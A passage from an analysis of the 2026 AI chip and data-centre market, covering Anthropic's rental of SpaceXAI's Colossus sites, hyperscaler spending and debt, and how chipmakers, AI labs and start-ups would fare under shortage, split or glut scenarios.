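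Patel pieced this account together from wafer orders and data-centre deals, and he calls it his own narrative. Even if his order of events is right, the sale may not have been a mistake. Google owns part of Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic does well. It also filled some of its data centres with Nvidia chips when it couldn't get enough TPUs, so the sale may have raised its costs more than it reduced its compute. The shortage eased within a year, as TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

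### Anthropic rents a rival's data centre

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The agreements also covered part of Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares those terms with the ones in Anthropic's October filing:

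| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total | about $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the agreements | May 2029 | during 2029 |
| Earliest date for 90 days' notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |

Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December, so the rent will soon run at about $37 billion a year.

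The June price works out to about $5.30 an hour per chip, at least twice what an H100 cost on a one-year contract in April. Part of the difference is because some of the chips are newer and faster than H100s. The rest may be a premium for getting hundreds of thousands of working chips within weeks.

SpaceXAI had its own reasons to rent out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that the company ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. Colossus 1 was awkward for training SpaceXAI's Grok models, but it could still be very useful to Anthropic, which needed chips to serve customers.

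SpaceX and Anthropic now depend on each other. SpaceX got 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion, from one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If there were a glut of chips, Anthropic could give notice and rent cheaper ones elsewhere. If the shortage got worse, SpaceX could take the chips back for its own models or demand more money.

Losing the SpaceX chips in 2027 would come at a bad time for Anthropic. About $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments is for deals that can still be ended, or that depend on a supplier finding money, sites or permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that amount after September 2027, so much of the replacement capacity may not be ready when SpaceX can first end its deal.

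### Can the buyers afford what they have reserved?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their full-year forecasts total $720 billion to $740 billion, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter. Spending would then barely grow, after rising 22 percent in the previous quarter. But these companies have already raised their forecasts once, from about $640 billion in January.

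The October reports also showed that the shortage itself can hold spending down. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

Cash is getting tighter too. Alphabet and Amazon already had negative free cash flow in July. *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that by October, Amazon's cloud business said it was sold out into 2028, while Meta was selling $35 billion of stock, about a quarter of its planned capex for the year. Cloud companies can still need outside money when demand is strong, because they pay for much of their equipment long before customers use it.

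Alphabet has also guaranteed rent that other companies owe on data centres. These guarantees covered $48.0 billion at the end of September, nearly three times as much as in December, and Alphabet has promised to back $27.7 billion more (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). If a tenant stops paying, Alphabet pays the rent and takes over the space. The space could be useful in a shortage, but in a glut Alphabet could end up paying for buildings that nobody needs.

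### Positions under five outcomes

The placements below are judgements based on each group's contracts, costs and dependence on others. "Growth slows" means factories can't keep up with demand. A slowdown caused by weak demand would look more like a glut.

| | Growth continues | Growth slows for everyone | Two tiers by cost | Separate national hardware | Glut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory makers | Strong | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Weak |
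| TSMC and ASML | Strong | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| Nvidia | Strong | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Weak |
| Hyperscalers with their own chips | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Mixed |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Strong | Mixed | Strong | Strong | Weak |
| Chinese developers | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | Weak at first | Mixed |
| Makers of open-weight models | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
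| Start-ups and universities | Weak | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | Strong |

**Memory makers** do well in a shortage because they can charge far more for the same output. A split by cost would hardly affect them as long as frontier developers kept buying everything they made. They would lose customers to CXMT if China built a separate supply chain. New factories could also turn the shortage into a glut, and long-term agreements would only partly protect memory makers from that.

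**TSMC and ASML** benefit from the same demand, and their caution would limit their losses in a glut. TSMC would still have expensive factories to pay for, and it could lose some of its power over customers if Samsung or Intel became a real alternative. ASML has room to raise its prices further. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI chips needs about $1.2 billion of EUV machines, while the finished data centre costs about $50 billion.

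A hardware split could be dangerous for TSMC. Stratechery argues that if only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, China would have reason to destroy TSMC's factories in Taiwan. It therefore supports selling Nvidia chips to China and letting Chinese companies buy from TSMC. American developers and cloud companies would also lose their strong positions if those factories were destroyed.

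**Nvidia** gains from any shortage in which it has more wafers than its rivals. In a glut, it would still have to pay for supplies it had ordered while its customers tried to delay purchases. Even in a shortage, it could lose market share if TSMC gave more wafers to Google and Amazon and developers were willing to use those companies' chips. Anthropic already has software that divides its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Forlini.

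**Hyperscalers with their own chips**, mainly Google and Amazon, can use their hardware or rent it out, so they can profit from either tier. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies also own older chips that are cheap to run. They would lose their advantage if they ran short of cash before customer payments caught up with their spending.

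How much a glut would hurt them depends partly on when they bought their chips. Matsuoka calculates what share of a data centre's tokens must sell at frontier prices for it to break even, and considers 10 to 20 percent realistic. For chips bought in 2026, the break-even share is 31 percent even if frontier prices hold. For those bought in 2028 or 2029, it is 10 to 17 percent if prices hold, but 21 to 38 percent if cheap models push prices down and memory stays expensive.

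Chips bought in 2027 need only 8 to 11 percent in every case he considers. Companies that reserved supply for that year may therefore be better placed than those that could get chips only before or after it.

**OpenAI and Anthropic** can outbid other buyers for hardware if their revenue keeps growing fast. But they depend on cloud companies that also build competing models and could keep more chips for themselves if supply tightens. Export controls help them by limiting their Chinese rivals. If the market splits into two tiers, they do well only while customers pay extra for the best models.

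A glut would be hardest on them if it came from weak demand. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. But most of the company's large compute deals can't be cancelled, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

Some of Anthropic's debts would also keep growing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent at 9 percent, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic repaid nothing for five years, it would owe $1.54 for each dollar borrowed. Anthropic would be much better placed if a glut came from new factories while demand stayed strong, because it could then rent more compute cheaply.

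**Chinese developers** can sell good, cheap models, but they have too few chips to serve as many customers as American companies do. Separate hardware would give Chinese chipmakers a protected market but leave developers short of memory for several years. Developers would be better placed if CXMT made much more HBM or Beijing let in more foreign chips. Export controls would limit how much they gained from a glut, even if chips were cheap.

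**Makers of open-weight models** do best in a market with two tiers, since most routine work doesn't need a frontier model. Slower growth at the frontier could also help them. If time horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, a lag of 4.4 months would leave closed models able to handle tasks 1.5 times as long as open-weight models can, compared with 2.3 times now. But if open-weight developers are behind because they lack chips, their lag would get longer and the gap might not shrink. They would also fall behind if frontier developers stopped selling access to their best models, which followers use for distillation.

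**Start-ups and universities** have the least protection in a shortage because few of them can sign large contracts years ahead. Designing its own chip is also risky for a start-up. Matsuoka gives a new company that puts its own chips in a new data centre a 25 percent chance of success, a 34 percent chance of mediocre results and a 41 percent chance of a loss. The company would avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin but would still have to buy expensive memory. By committing money in stages and stopping if conditions got worse, it could cut the chance of losing its investment to about 24 percent.

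Public research machines could help universities, especially if governments want domestic hardware. Matsuoka notes that governments buy such machines for research or national goals, so they don't have to recoup the cost by selling tokens. A chip glut would help universities and start-ups more by making chips cheap to rent, unless the same downturn also cut off investment in start-ups and universities' research budgets.
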